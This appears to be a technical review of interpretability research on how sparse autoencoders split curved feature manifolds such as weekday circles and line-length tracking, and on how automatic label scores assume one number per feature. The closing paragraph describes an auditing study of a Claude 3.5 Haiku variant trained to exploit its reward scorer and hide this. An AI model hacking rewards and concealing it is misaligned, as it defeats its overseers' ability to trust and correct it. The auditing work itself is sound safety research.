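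Years are the clearest example. The researchers gave the model 199 sentences, each consisting of "The date is" and a year, and plotted the ten most active features of each SAE. In most SAEs, some features responded to the last digit, so their activity rose and fell every ten years. Others carried information about the decade. For example, a feature for years ending in 3 would be active for 1983, 1993 and 2003, and the decade features would distinguish between them.

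Bhalla and colleagues describe this model's representation of years as a helix. If each turn spans ten years, all the years ending in 3 lie along one side, so a feature that fires on those years covers a single region of the helix, even though the years are scattered along a timeline.

For weekdays, researchers spread artificial points through the three main dimensions around the circle and marked which sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature responded most strongly to each point. Individual features covered individual days, but the borders between them depended on the type of SAE. SAEs that limit the number of active features tended to divide the space into wedges, while SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it along straight lines. A border between two features may therefore reflect the SAE's design more than the model. We would also expect one feature per day if the model represents the days as seven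 separate states, so this result does not show that the SAE broke up a continuous curve.

Temperature is a better example because it varies continuously. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature manifold and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" at the other, with no mention of a scale in either label.

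The fragments also differ between SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the same activations learned directions that matched poorly. But for points on a single manifold, the SAEs' feature strengths arranged the points in very similar ways. Two SAEs can therefore produce different features for the same model without either misrepresenting the shape.

### Finding the fragments that belong together

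Engels and colleagues looked for circles by grouping features with similar directions, but this can fail to group features that belong to the same shape. If an SAE represents a circle with two features that act as axes, those features are perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0. If it instead uses a separate feature for each day of the week, the features for Monday and Thursday point 154° apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.90.

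Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. They record each feature *i* as on (*s*ᵢ = 1) or off (*s*ᵢ = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

Here *h*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is on. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to be on together and negative if they exclude each other, after controlling for every other feature. Controlling for the others matters because two features may be on together only because both tend to be on with a third.

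Captured shapes give mostly positive values of *J*, because the whole group is active at every point. Shattered shapes give mostly negative values, because a point on Thursday's stretch of the circle can't also be on Monday's. Diluted shapes give a mixture. The method therefore searches for groups with large positive or negative values of *J*.

The researchers compared measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature, which they had chosen using labelled data. The Ising model's coupling *J* separated the three groups clearly, while similarity of direction and ordinary correlation did not. But a much simpler measure, how often one feature is on when another is, did about as well as *J*. The test supports grouping features by their activity, but it does not show that the Ising model is necessary.

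Applied to a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still regard regrouping as a workaround. They mostly find dilution in real SAEs, and its mixed signs give the least distinct groups. Some features also serve several concepts.

A group of features that forms a recognisable shape still needs testing. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) grouped SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to look for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, in which the corners are distinct states and the points between them are mixtures. Five of the 13 promising groups passed a test of whether position within the shape helped to predict anything, and steering supported only one of those five.

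### How one curve can use up an SAE

Splitting a common curve may also stop an SAE from finding other features, because training puts each direction where it reduces the loss most. Suppose that months appear in one token in a thousand, and that one more direction for months would remove 1% of the loss on those tokens. A direction for a feature that appears in one token in a million would reduce the total loss by at most a tenth as much, even if the SAE has no direction for that feature yet, so dividing the months more finely would lower the loss more.

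Michaud and colleagues turn this into a model of how an SAE shares out its directions. It minimises

Σ *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is how often feature *i* appears, *n*ᵢ is the number of directions it gets, and *L*ᵢ is the loss that remains. They assume that the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1 + α), and that the loss on a manifold falls as *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, common manifolds take a growing share of the directions. The number of features that an SAE with *N* directions finds then grows only as *N*^((1 + β)/(1 + α)).

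In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed a single direction. An SAE with 100 million directions found only about 3 million features, because it used the rest of its directions to represent the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, since nobody knows α or β for a real model, but their toy experiments give a reason to doubt it. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs did not tile the shape, and the loss soon stopped falling. One likely reason is that a feature switches on above a fixed threshold, so a Thursday point far from the centre would also activate the features for Wednesday and Friday. Points on the weekday circle in GPT-2 also vary in distance from the centre. The results from Llama show that SAEs split real shapes, but not that any one shape takes up a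 large share of their directions.

### Charging for blocks instead of directions

If a charge for each active direction encourages splitting, one remedy is to charge for groups of directions. Fel and colleagues do this with block-sparse featurizers, the method that found a single feature for every orientation of a curve in InceptionV1. A block is a set of *b* directions that spans a small subspace. For each activation *x*, the featurizer calculates a list of coordinates **z**_g for every block *g*. In two of its three versions, it then keeps a fixed number of blocks, those whose coordinates have the greatest norm (length), and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction is the sum over the active blocks:

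*x* ≈ Σ **z**_g **D**_g

where **D**_g holds the block's directions. Using all the directions in a block counts no more towards the limit than using one of them, so nothing is gained by splitting a circle that fits inside a block.

A block's norm shows how strongly the concept is present, and its coordinates show where the input lies on it, such as the distance from the centre and the angle on the weekday circle. An ordinary SAE feature has one number, which can give only the strength. A single coordinate in a block has no meaning of its own, because we can rotate the block's axes and adjust the coordinates to match without changing anything else. To get useful axes, Fel and colleagues apply PCA to what each block contributes across many inputs.

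Grouping directions into blocks also shortens the description of which directions are active. Suppose each block has three directions. Specifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while specifying the same 24 directions individually out of 12,288 takes about 247 bits.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun tested their method on sums of 128 known features, half of them straight and half curved. The best-matching block recovered on average between 0.93 and 0.97 of the variation in a feature, depending on the version of the method. An ordinary SAE recovered about 0.53, even though it could use several of its best directions against each single block. No method could have recovered more than 0.99. But the artificial data had exactly the structure that the method assumes, so these scores measure how well it works when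 that assumption is true.

Giving each unit several dimensions is not enough. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own local axes. This method scored only 0.38 on the same test, because it treats each activation as belonging to one region, and no single region can separate the day from the month in "a Monday in January". When Fel and colleagues let the contributions of several regions add up, the score rose to 0.88.

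They also trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, to estimate how many dimensions its concepts need. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block effectively used between two and four ambient dimensions. Language models may need larger blocks, since Haiku's representation of character count occupies about six dimensions and GPT-J's number helix occupies up to eight.

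### Blocks that split

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, August 2026) repeated the artificial test with 256 three-dimensional blocks. It also tried grouping an ordinary SAE's features after training, and added a second dataset in which some concepts tended to appear together. The table gives the average share of each feature's variation that each method recovered.

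| Method | Concepts appear independently | Some concepts appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE with features grouped by a method called ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE with features grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping the SAE's features helped a lot, but less when concepts appeared together, because the grouping methods then treated separate concepts as parts of one shape. Concepts often appear together in text, so this is a serious problem for regrouping features in language models. Co-occurrence did not affect the block-sparse featurizer.

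It still split some features, usually between two blocks. In ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, every feature was recovered whole by a single block in at least one run, but some features split in one run and not in the next. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, and allowing more active blocks made it worse.

The two blocks usually represented nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram therefore devised a selection rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together. Each block then has to learn to reconstruct the whole shape alone, and eventually the same block always represents it. On the harder dataset, the share of manifolds that a single block recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

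Blocks of a fixed size can also merge features. A three-dimensional block sometimes held three unrelated straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training kept putting features in blocks of the wrong size. In real image models, they found that most features were spread over several blocks.

### Evidence from language models

Dalili and Mahdavi trained a similar method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It learns groups of directions and adjusts the number of dimensions in each. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, 77 features of an ordinary SAE responded to the names of months, and the 12 most important accounted for 28% of the activity across all 77. With the new method, only eight groups responded, and the top two accounted for 67%. Inside the leading group, the average activations for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

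This clearly reduced splitting, although the months still occupied more than one group. The groups also reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately than an SAE of matching size. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks are a poor match for language, where features may form hierarchies or depend on earlier text.

Results from a robot model give some idea of whether blocks are better than SAE features for changing what a model does. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers changed features at the word for the object in the instructions to try to make the robot reach for a different object. On average, changing 2.2 blocks reproduced 84% of the effect of replacing the whole activation, and changing 3.5 SAE features reproduced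 82%.

Blocks gave the researchers fewer things to interpret than SAE features did, but not consistently better control. Each block had three dimensions, so the blocks involved more than six numbers, while the SAE features involved fewer than four. At the image tokens, the SAE was more effective (97% against 85%), though it needed 36 features against 20 blocks.

### A direction, a group or a block

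One direction is enough to describe a feature that varies only in strength. A feature with an order or a cycle is better described by the subspace that contains its whole shape, together with the positions of inputs in that subspace. A block provides both if it captures the whole shape. If researchers have only an ordinary SAE, they can use a group of its features to define the same subspace, but they have to check that the group is complete and contains nothing unrelated.

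The individual features are still worth keeping because they can carry details that the curve omits, as Haiku's count features do with line width. When a model treats values as separate states, as Llama 3.1 8B seems to do with the names of days, seven features and their order may describe the representation better than a continuous circle. Finding a two-dimensional block for weekdays would not show which description is right, because such a block can hold either seven separate clusters or an unbroken ring.

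## Why the usual score for a label assumes one number per feature

Every feature needs a label that fits, whether the feature is one direction, a group of directions or a block. Language models usually write the labels and also check them. The usual scores for this check are designed for features that vary only in strength, which causes problems for features that also have a shape.

### From excerpts to a correlation

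Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring to check GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. If a label is good, a reader who knows only the label should be able to predict when the neuron is active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to SAE features in five steps:

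1. A program takes a 64-token excerpt from each of 50,000 lines of web text and records the feature's activity on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. It finds the 20 excerpts with the highest activity and gives five of them to GPT-4, along with the numbers.
3. GPT-4 writes a label.
4. A second language model, the simulator, reads the label and predicts the activity on each token of ten other excerpts, five with high activity and five chosen at random.
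5. The program calculates the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

The correlation is:

*r* = Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)(*p*ₜ − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)² × Σ(*p*ₜ − *p̄*)²)

Here *a*ₜ is the actual activity on token *t*, *p*ₜ is the simulator's prediction, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages over all tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activity, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

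The method needs a single number per token in three places. The first step records this number, the second ranks the excerpts by it, and the formula compares it with the prediction. A position on a circle can't be used to rank excerpts, because a circle has no highest point.

High scores were rare at first. In OpenAI's summary under the same title, just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Pipelines have improved since then, but newer ones still start from a single number. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, define a feature's activity as the inner product ⟨**h**, **v**⟩ of the activation **h** and a direction **v**. With that direction fixed, they look for the label with the highest average correlation.

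### Scoring the weekday circle

To score a label for the idealised weekday circle, we must first turn each point into one number. One option is its distance from the centre, which is also how a block measures strength. This distance is 1 for all seven days, so over weekday tokens alone, *a*ₜ − *ā* is always 0 and the correlation is undefined. In ordinary text, where other tokens are at 0, the label "a day of the week" lets the simulator predict every value correctly and scores 1. Adding the calendar order to the label cannot raise this score, and adding a false order might not lower it.

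The other option is to read the circle along a direction, as an SAE feature does. A feature that points at Monday, with negative readings set to 0, gives these values from Monday to Sunday:

1, 0.62, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.62

Suppose the label is "Monday" and the simulator predicts 1 for Monday and 0 for the other days. The actual values average 0.32 and the predictions average 0.14, so the correlation is 0.68 / √(1.06 × 0.86) ≈ 0.71. The label gets a fairly good score even though it misses Sunday and Tuesday. The table compares this label with two alternatives, assuming all seven days are equally common.

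| Label | Predictions for Monday, its neighbours and the other days | Correlation over weekdays only | Correlation in text where weekdays are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Day of the week" | 1, 1, 1 | Undefined | 0.64 |
| "Monday" | 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| "Monday, and less strongly Sunday and Tuesday" | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Simulation scoring can therefore reward a label for mentioning the neighbours, but in practice the test may contain too few Sundays and Tuesdays for this to affect the score. The excerpts with the highest activity would nearly all contain "Monday", and random excerpts rarely contain a weekday at all, so the label "Monday" would score close to 1.

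The score also depends on the choice of axis. An axis pointing halfway between Monday and Tuesday gives a reading of 0.90 for both days, 0.22 for Sunday and Wednesday, and 0 for the rest. Turning the axis 26° from Monday to this halfway point raises the score of the label "Monday or Tuesday" over the seven days from 0.80 to 0.97 and lowers that of "Monday" from 0.71 to 0.63, even though the circle and the positions of the days stay the same.

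Bills and colleagues used this freedom deliberately, alternating between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to raise the label's score. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. This is a sensible way to find directions that short phrases describe well, but on a circle a high score mainly shows that the chosen axis suits the phrase.

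### Active or not

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two dominant systems in current practice are OpenAI's simulation scoring and Delphi, the open pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Delphi's main scores use simpler tasks, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads the label and judges which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label. Both cost about a thirtieth as much as simulating one token at a time.

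These scores reduce a feature to active or inactive. The paper argues that this loses little information, because SAE features are inactive on nearly all text. Guessing zero when a feature is inactive and its average activity when it is active predicts most of its variation.

The argument works for the feature that points at Monday. In text where weekdays are rare, knowing only whether this feature is active accounts for 95% of the variation in its activity. But the argument fails for position in the plane, because the average position of the seven days is the centre, where tokens unrelated to weekdays also lie. Knowing that a weekday is present therefore accounts for none of the variation in position.

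Other pipelines make the same reduction. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, treats an excerpt as active if the feature's activation on any token exceeds 1% of its maximum, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains, so Tuesday at 0.62 and Monday at 1 both count as active. The score is the share of 14 excerpts that the model classifies correctly. The three scores in *DECODE* (2026), a recent pipeline for Gemma 2 9B, are also all classification tasks.

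Detection can even reverse the ranking in the table. The Monday feature is active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, so the label "Monday" matches only a third of the activating excerpts. If it matches none of the inactive excerpts, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and inactive excerpts, is 0.67. "Day of the week" matches all the activating excerpts. It also wrongly matches excerpts about Wednesday to Saturday, but random inactive excerpts seldom mention those days, so it scores close to 1.

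The research group EleutherAI warns of a similar problem with simulation scoring. For a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but simulation gives higher scores to labels that cover all the active cases. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* suggests taking inactive examples from features with similar directions. For the Monday feature, such examples would probably include other weekdays, which would show that "day of the week" is too broad but wouldn't test the order of the days.

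### Scoring what a feature does

All these scores compare a label with the text on which a feature is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons also describe what the neurons do. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates and little causal support.

Intervention scoring addresses this by strengthening a feature while the model writes. A second language model then estimates how likely the label is, given the resulting text:

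*S* = average log *p*(label | steered text) − average log *p*(label | ordinary text)

The researchers adjust the strength of the intervention until the model's next-token probabilities shift by a set amount, because a strong enough intervention could make any feature look easy to describe. In Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One such feature promoted words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description.

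Intervention scoring provides evidence about how a model uses a feature, but it still assumes one number per feature. In the published version, the intervention strengthens one direction, and the scoring prompt describes the text as containing "an amplified amount of" whatever the label names. That format suits a push towards Monday, but not a turn of three days around the circle, which should change Monday to Thursday and Friday to Monday. Averaged over all starting days, the turn would not amplify any particular day. The scoring formula would allow such an intervention, but the scorer would also need to know the starting day.

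Ablation scoring, an earlier method from Bills and colleagues, could be easier to extend. It replaces a neuron's activity with the simulator's predictions while the model runs. The score is 1 − *D*ₛ/*D*ₘ, where *D*ₛ is how much this changes the model's output and *D*ₘ is how much the output changes if the neuron stays at its average activity. A perfect simulation scores 1. Atkinson and Feucht note that the method takes a lot of compute, so the original project mostly relied on correlation.

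The ablation formula does not require each feature to be a single number. A simulator could predict positions on a circle, and researchers could put those positions into the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiment with the helix was close to this, but it used an equation instead of a label and simulator.

### How much the scores depend on the test

Even for one-dimensional features, scores can change a lot when the feature and SAE stay the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the choice of examples, the text source, the explainer and the label's wording for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Values below 0.5 indicate poor reliability. In the table, each cell gives the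 result for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation than the design of the SAE. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE design for less than 7%. Average scores across many features stayed fairly stable, but the ten best features in one random draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. Some of the differences between text sources may be real, because a feature can be specific to one kind of text.

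The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so the exact figures may not generalise. It also tested whether scores are consistent, not whether they are correct. But the last row is encouraging for simulation and detection, because it suggests that their scores depend mostly on a label's meaning when the examples stay the same. To find out whether mentioning order improves a label, researchers should compare both versions on identical excerpts, preferably over several draws.

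Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how high a score could be without any information from the label. One test used fuzzing examples for 500 GPT-2 features from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their labels. In 91% of the activating examples, the feature was most active on the middle token of the excerpt. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a rule that only counted the marks, and so depended less on the reconstruction, still reached 0.969.

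Simulation scoring had a similar weakness. OpenAI's released data lists each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. A baseline that predicted activity on every token of those five excerpts, and none elsewhere, had an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. A predictor can therefore reach a score of this size without knowing which tokens activate the neuron. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this shortcut.

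In a small test, Chen did not find that the shortcuts change which features rank highest. Labels clearly helped when the excerpts started at random points. Jev, a commercial model, averaged 0.331 on these excerpts with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting each score beside that of the best rule that ignores the label. A score for shape also needs comparing with the score for a label that names the subject but not the shape. A simulator has already learned the order of the week, so it might predict a circle from the label "day of the week" alone.

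### Scores for positions

The most direct repair would be to have the simulator predict a position for each token. The score could then be the share of the variation in position that the predictions explain:

*R*² = 1 − Σ|**x**ₜ − **x̂**ₜ|² / Σ|**x**ₜ − **x̄**|²

Here **x**ₜ is the actual position, **x̂**ₜ is the prediction and **x̄** is the average position. Because the starting day and the direction around the circle are conventions, the scorer would have to rotate, flip and resize the predicted shape to fit the real one. It should choose these adjustments using some examples and calculate the score on others.

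On the idealised circle, a simulator that predicts the same point for every weekday scores 0. One that spaces the days evenly in calendar order scores 1, and one that spaces them in alphabetical order scores 0.22. Unlike the scalar scores, this score is higher when the order is correct.

Nobody appears to have published such a score for text labels on manifolds. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) takes a similar approach, but it starts from a hypothesis about a manifold rather than an explainer's label.

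Descriptions of whole activations already have a vector score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how well a second model can rebuild an activation from its description, using the same *R*² formula, and report values of 0.6 to 0.8. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses an equivalent training reward, −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original and rebuilt activations. If an activation contained only the weekday circle, rebuilding Monday as Tuesday would give a penalty of 0.75, and rebuilding it as Thursday would give 3.80, so the penalty reflects distance around the circle. The weekday plane is only a small part of a real activation, so the difference between the two penalties would be much smaller.

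This score also doesn't show that the text describes the geometry. The second model could rebuild the activation perfectly from the description "Monday" if it has learned where Monday lies. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more broadly, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that successful reconstruction shows that a text identifies an activation, but the text can still give a false account of what the activation does. Interventions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some separate evidence. When they edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and steered with the difference, the model's rhyme changed about half the time.

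For cyclic features, circular correlation would be simpler than predicting full positions. If α is the actual angle of a day and β the predicted one, a version that compares every pair of days is:

*r*ᶜ = Σ sin(αᵢ − αⱼ) sin(βᵢ − βⱼ) / √(Σ sin²(αᵢ − αⱼ) × Σ sin²(βᵢ − βⱼ))

With circular correlation, calendar order scores 1 whichever day comes first, reversed order scores −1, and alphabetical order scores 0.03. The sign can be ignored because the direction around the circle is a convention. Another common version of the measure subtracts the average angle first, which doesn't work here because seven evenly spaced days have no average angle. Circular correlation doesn't measure distance from the centre, and a token unrelated to weekdays has no angle, so a separate score would have to cover whether a weekday is present. None of the pipelines described here uses circular correlation, and it hasn't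 been tested as a score for labels.

Researchers could instead score a group of features jointly. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) includes such a test. GPT-4o is given up to five labels from a cluster of features and has to pick another label from the same cluster out of five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Given "Monday" and "Tuesday", for example, it should pick "Thursday" over "legal clauses". The test measures whether the labels belong together, but an unordered set of days would pass as easily as days arranged in a circle. Similarly, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a language model group features by their labels and the contexts in which they are active, rather than by their geometry.

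A joint score for shape could measure how well a description predicts the similarity between each pair of directions. Seven weekday directions form 21 pairs. On the idealised circle, the cosine similarity is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart, so a description of the circle predicts all 21 values. This score is also untested.

The last repair is to use a description to predict the results of steering before running the experiment. For the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the description "weekdays in calendar order on a circle, read as the starting day" predicts that moving the activation to Thursday's position will change the answer to "Saturday". Researchers could compare the predicted and actual probabilities, including at points between the days, where a continuous ring and seven separate states should behave differently.

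Li and colleagues come closest to this. They trained language models to predict whether replacing part of an activation would change another model's output, and what the new output would be. But their models predicted the results of individual replacements, not the consequences of a label. Someone would still have to build a test for labels on manifolds, and it would take more compute than detection because each prediction needs its own intervention. It would also be the only one of these repairs that tests how the model uses the shape.

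### If SAE features are the real units

A defender of the usual scores could argue that if the model's real units are separate features, each with one strength, then a score should use one number per feature. The evidence that Llama 3.1 8B treats the names of days as seven states makes this plausible for days of the week. Suppose each day has a feature that switches on only when its reading exceeds 0.62. Each feature is then active on one day, and the labels "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on all score 1.

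This reply works for the labels of individual features. But all seven labels would still score 1 if the model arranged the days around the circle in a random order. The scores don't measure how the units relate to each other, and a model can use those relations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the boundary heads work because the directions for neighbouring character counts lie next to each other on a curve.

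We also have reason to doubt that SAE features are the real units, since different SAEs divide the same manifold into different features. In experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, the features approximated a curved manifold with straight pieces, and using more features gave a closer approximation. We would expect this if the pieces were partly a product of the SAE.

A list of separate labels loses more information when the reader doesn't already know how the features are related. Anyone can put the seven days in order, and labels such as "35 to 55 characters" and "45 to 65 characters" contain their own order. More is lost with an unfamiliar quantity, such as the imprecision of scientific measurements, which Bhalla and colleagues came across by grouping features. Separate labels for these features could all score well even if a reader couldn't tell from them that the features belong on one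 scale.

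## Whether language-model explainers notice order and cycles

An explainer can miss the order in a feature, such as a cycle, because the examples it receives don't show it or because it fails to recognise it when they do. The first problem requires better examples, and the second requires a better explainer.

### What the top excerpts leave out

The explainer usually receives the excerpts on which one feature is most active. If the feature's tuning curve has a single peak, these excerpts all come from the peak. Suppose a feature responds most strongly 62 characters after a line break and nothing else affects it. If tokens average five characters, about 2,000 out of 10,000 lines have a token that ends exactly 62 characters in, and these tokens would all tie for the highest activity. An explainer that received the top 20 examples would never get a token at 50 or 75 characters, where the activity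 is lower.

Real features usually respond to other things as well, which can mislead the explainer. Among the 2,000 tokens at the peak, a small extra response to verbs could fill the top 20 with verbs. The explainer could then reasonably answer "verbs", even if the character count accounts for most of the feature's activity.

The count also never appears in the text as a number. To work it out, the explainer would have to find the last line break, which may lie outside the excerpt, and add up the lengths of words it receives as tokens rather than letters. Bracket depth and table columns are similarly hard to determine from an excerpt. Years are easier because their digits are in the text.

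Explaining one feature at a time hides order too. If seven features each point at a different day of the idealised weekday circle, their responses to all seven days form a table of 49 numbers, in which each row is the row above shifted one place. The full table shows the whole cycle, but Monday's row shows only which days are next to Monday, and the top excerpts for Monday don't show even that. Bhalla and colleagues argue for tools that analyse groups of features together, partly because single features obscure the geometry.

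### Position features with plausible labels

In February 2026, Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech compared automatic labels with tuning curves for features that follow the character count. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them to a width of 150 characters, and marked each token with the number of characters since the last break.

Gemma 2 9B predicted 78% of the breaks correctly, while the GPT-2 models predicted between 12% and 20%. Size was not the main reason for the difference, because Pythia-410M, which is smaller than GPT-2 XL, got 64%. A linear probe for the count reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2.

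For each of the three models, Sinii and Balagansky took a public SAE at the layer where the probe worked best. They averaged each feature's activity at every character count and ranked the features by how much this average varied along the line. They could find features with hill-shaped tuning curves because they ranked by variation rather than by a steady rise or fall. One Llama feature peaks near 62 characters and one Gemma feature near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover almost the whole line. GPT-2's curves are less clean, and more of their activity is near the ends of the line.

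Together, the features also capture most of the curve. When the researchers kept only the part of the average activations that lay along the selected features' directions, the path in Llama and Gemma barely changed. An explainer given the features as a group and the count for each token would have had nearly everything it needed to describe the curve.

The automatic labels on Neuronpedia often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. Sinii and Balagansky displayed the labels beside the tuning curves but did not score them, so the study gives no failure rate. Some labels may be incomplete rather than wrong, because the ranking used only the average activity at each count, and a feature's average can vary along the line even if the feature responds mainly to something else. Measuring how much of each feature's total variation the count explains would distinguish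 incomplete labels from wrong ones.

The study also provides an example of how easily an open curve can look like a cycle when the data stops after one turn. In Llama, the average activations turn in the same direction in 99% of steps when plotted on the two largest principal components, and a fitted line gives one full turn every 155 characters. The figure is almost the same for Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. But the lines of text in the test were only 150 characters wide, and Todd and colleagues found no second turn in Llama's three main dimensions on longer lines.

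### Patterns in number series

Even if a pipeline solved the data problem by giving the explainer a table of a feature's average activity at each value, the explainer would still have to recognise any pattern in the numbers and say so when there was none. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities in *The Idola Tribus of AI*. The title borrows Francis Bacon's term for the human tendency to suppose more order in the world than there is.

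Five language models received the first five numbers of each of 724 series and were asked to state the regularity in one sentence. A second run used a prompt that allowed the answer "random". One of the models, OpenAI's o3, judged all the answers. The table gives the average success rate across the five models. For the last five kinds of series, "random" counted as a success.

| Series | Example | Original prompt | "Random" allowed |
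|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Constant ratio | 3, −6, 12, −24, 48 | 99% | 100% |
| Steadily growing steps | 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 | 85% | 88% |
| Equal steps, one number off by 1 | 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 42% | 54% |
| Constant ratio, one number off by 1 | 3, −6, 11, −24, 48 | 34% | 45% |
| Growing steps, one number off by 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 | 42% | 52% |
| Random but increasing | 17, 25, 33, 43, 50 | 35% | 56% |
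| Random | 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 | 27% | 78% |

With the original prompt, the models described only 13% of the random series as random. They usually invented a rule that did not fit the numbers. Some explanations from o3 and o4-mini involved atomic numbers, tarot cards or telephone country codes. When o3 judged its own explanations of the 100 random series, it accepted only 52, so it could often recognise its own bad explanations.

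Letting the models answer "random" helped four of the five, but a higher success rate can include more missed patterns. For growing steps with one wrong number, o4-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 86%, but it called 59% of these series random, and the share for which it described a valid pattern fell from 64% to 27%. An explainer also needs to avoid calling patterned series random, because average activities from real features are noisy and so resemble the series with one wrong number more than the clean ones.

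None of the series repeats, so the experiment doesn't test cycles, and five numbers are too few to cover the days of even one week. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are much better at mathematics, so they would probably do better on the nearly regular series. It is harder to predict whether they would still invent patterns, because one extra sentence in the prompt reduced the problem so much. That suggests the models invented patterns to supply what the prompt asked for, as Ishikawa and colleagues also propose, and not because they couldn't detect randomness.

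### Explainers that run experiments

An explainer could also be an agent, a language model that chooses its own tests. For the feature that peaks at 62 characters, it could write lines of many lengths, record the feature's activity and plot the result. Gurnee and colleagues did this by hand when they couldn't tell Haiku's line-break features apart by reading examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an agent from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that investigates a whole model in this way. It asks the model questions, inspects its activations, and forms and tests hypotheses. They gave it a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. SAE features did not reliably help the agent find this underlying cause, because they showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what the habits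 had in common. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in text, did help, even when the agent could not search the model's training data.

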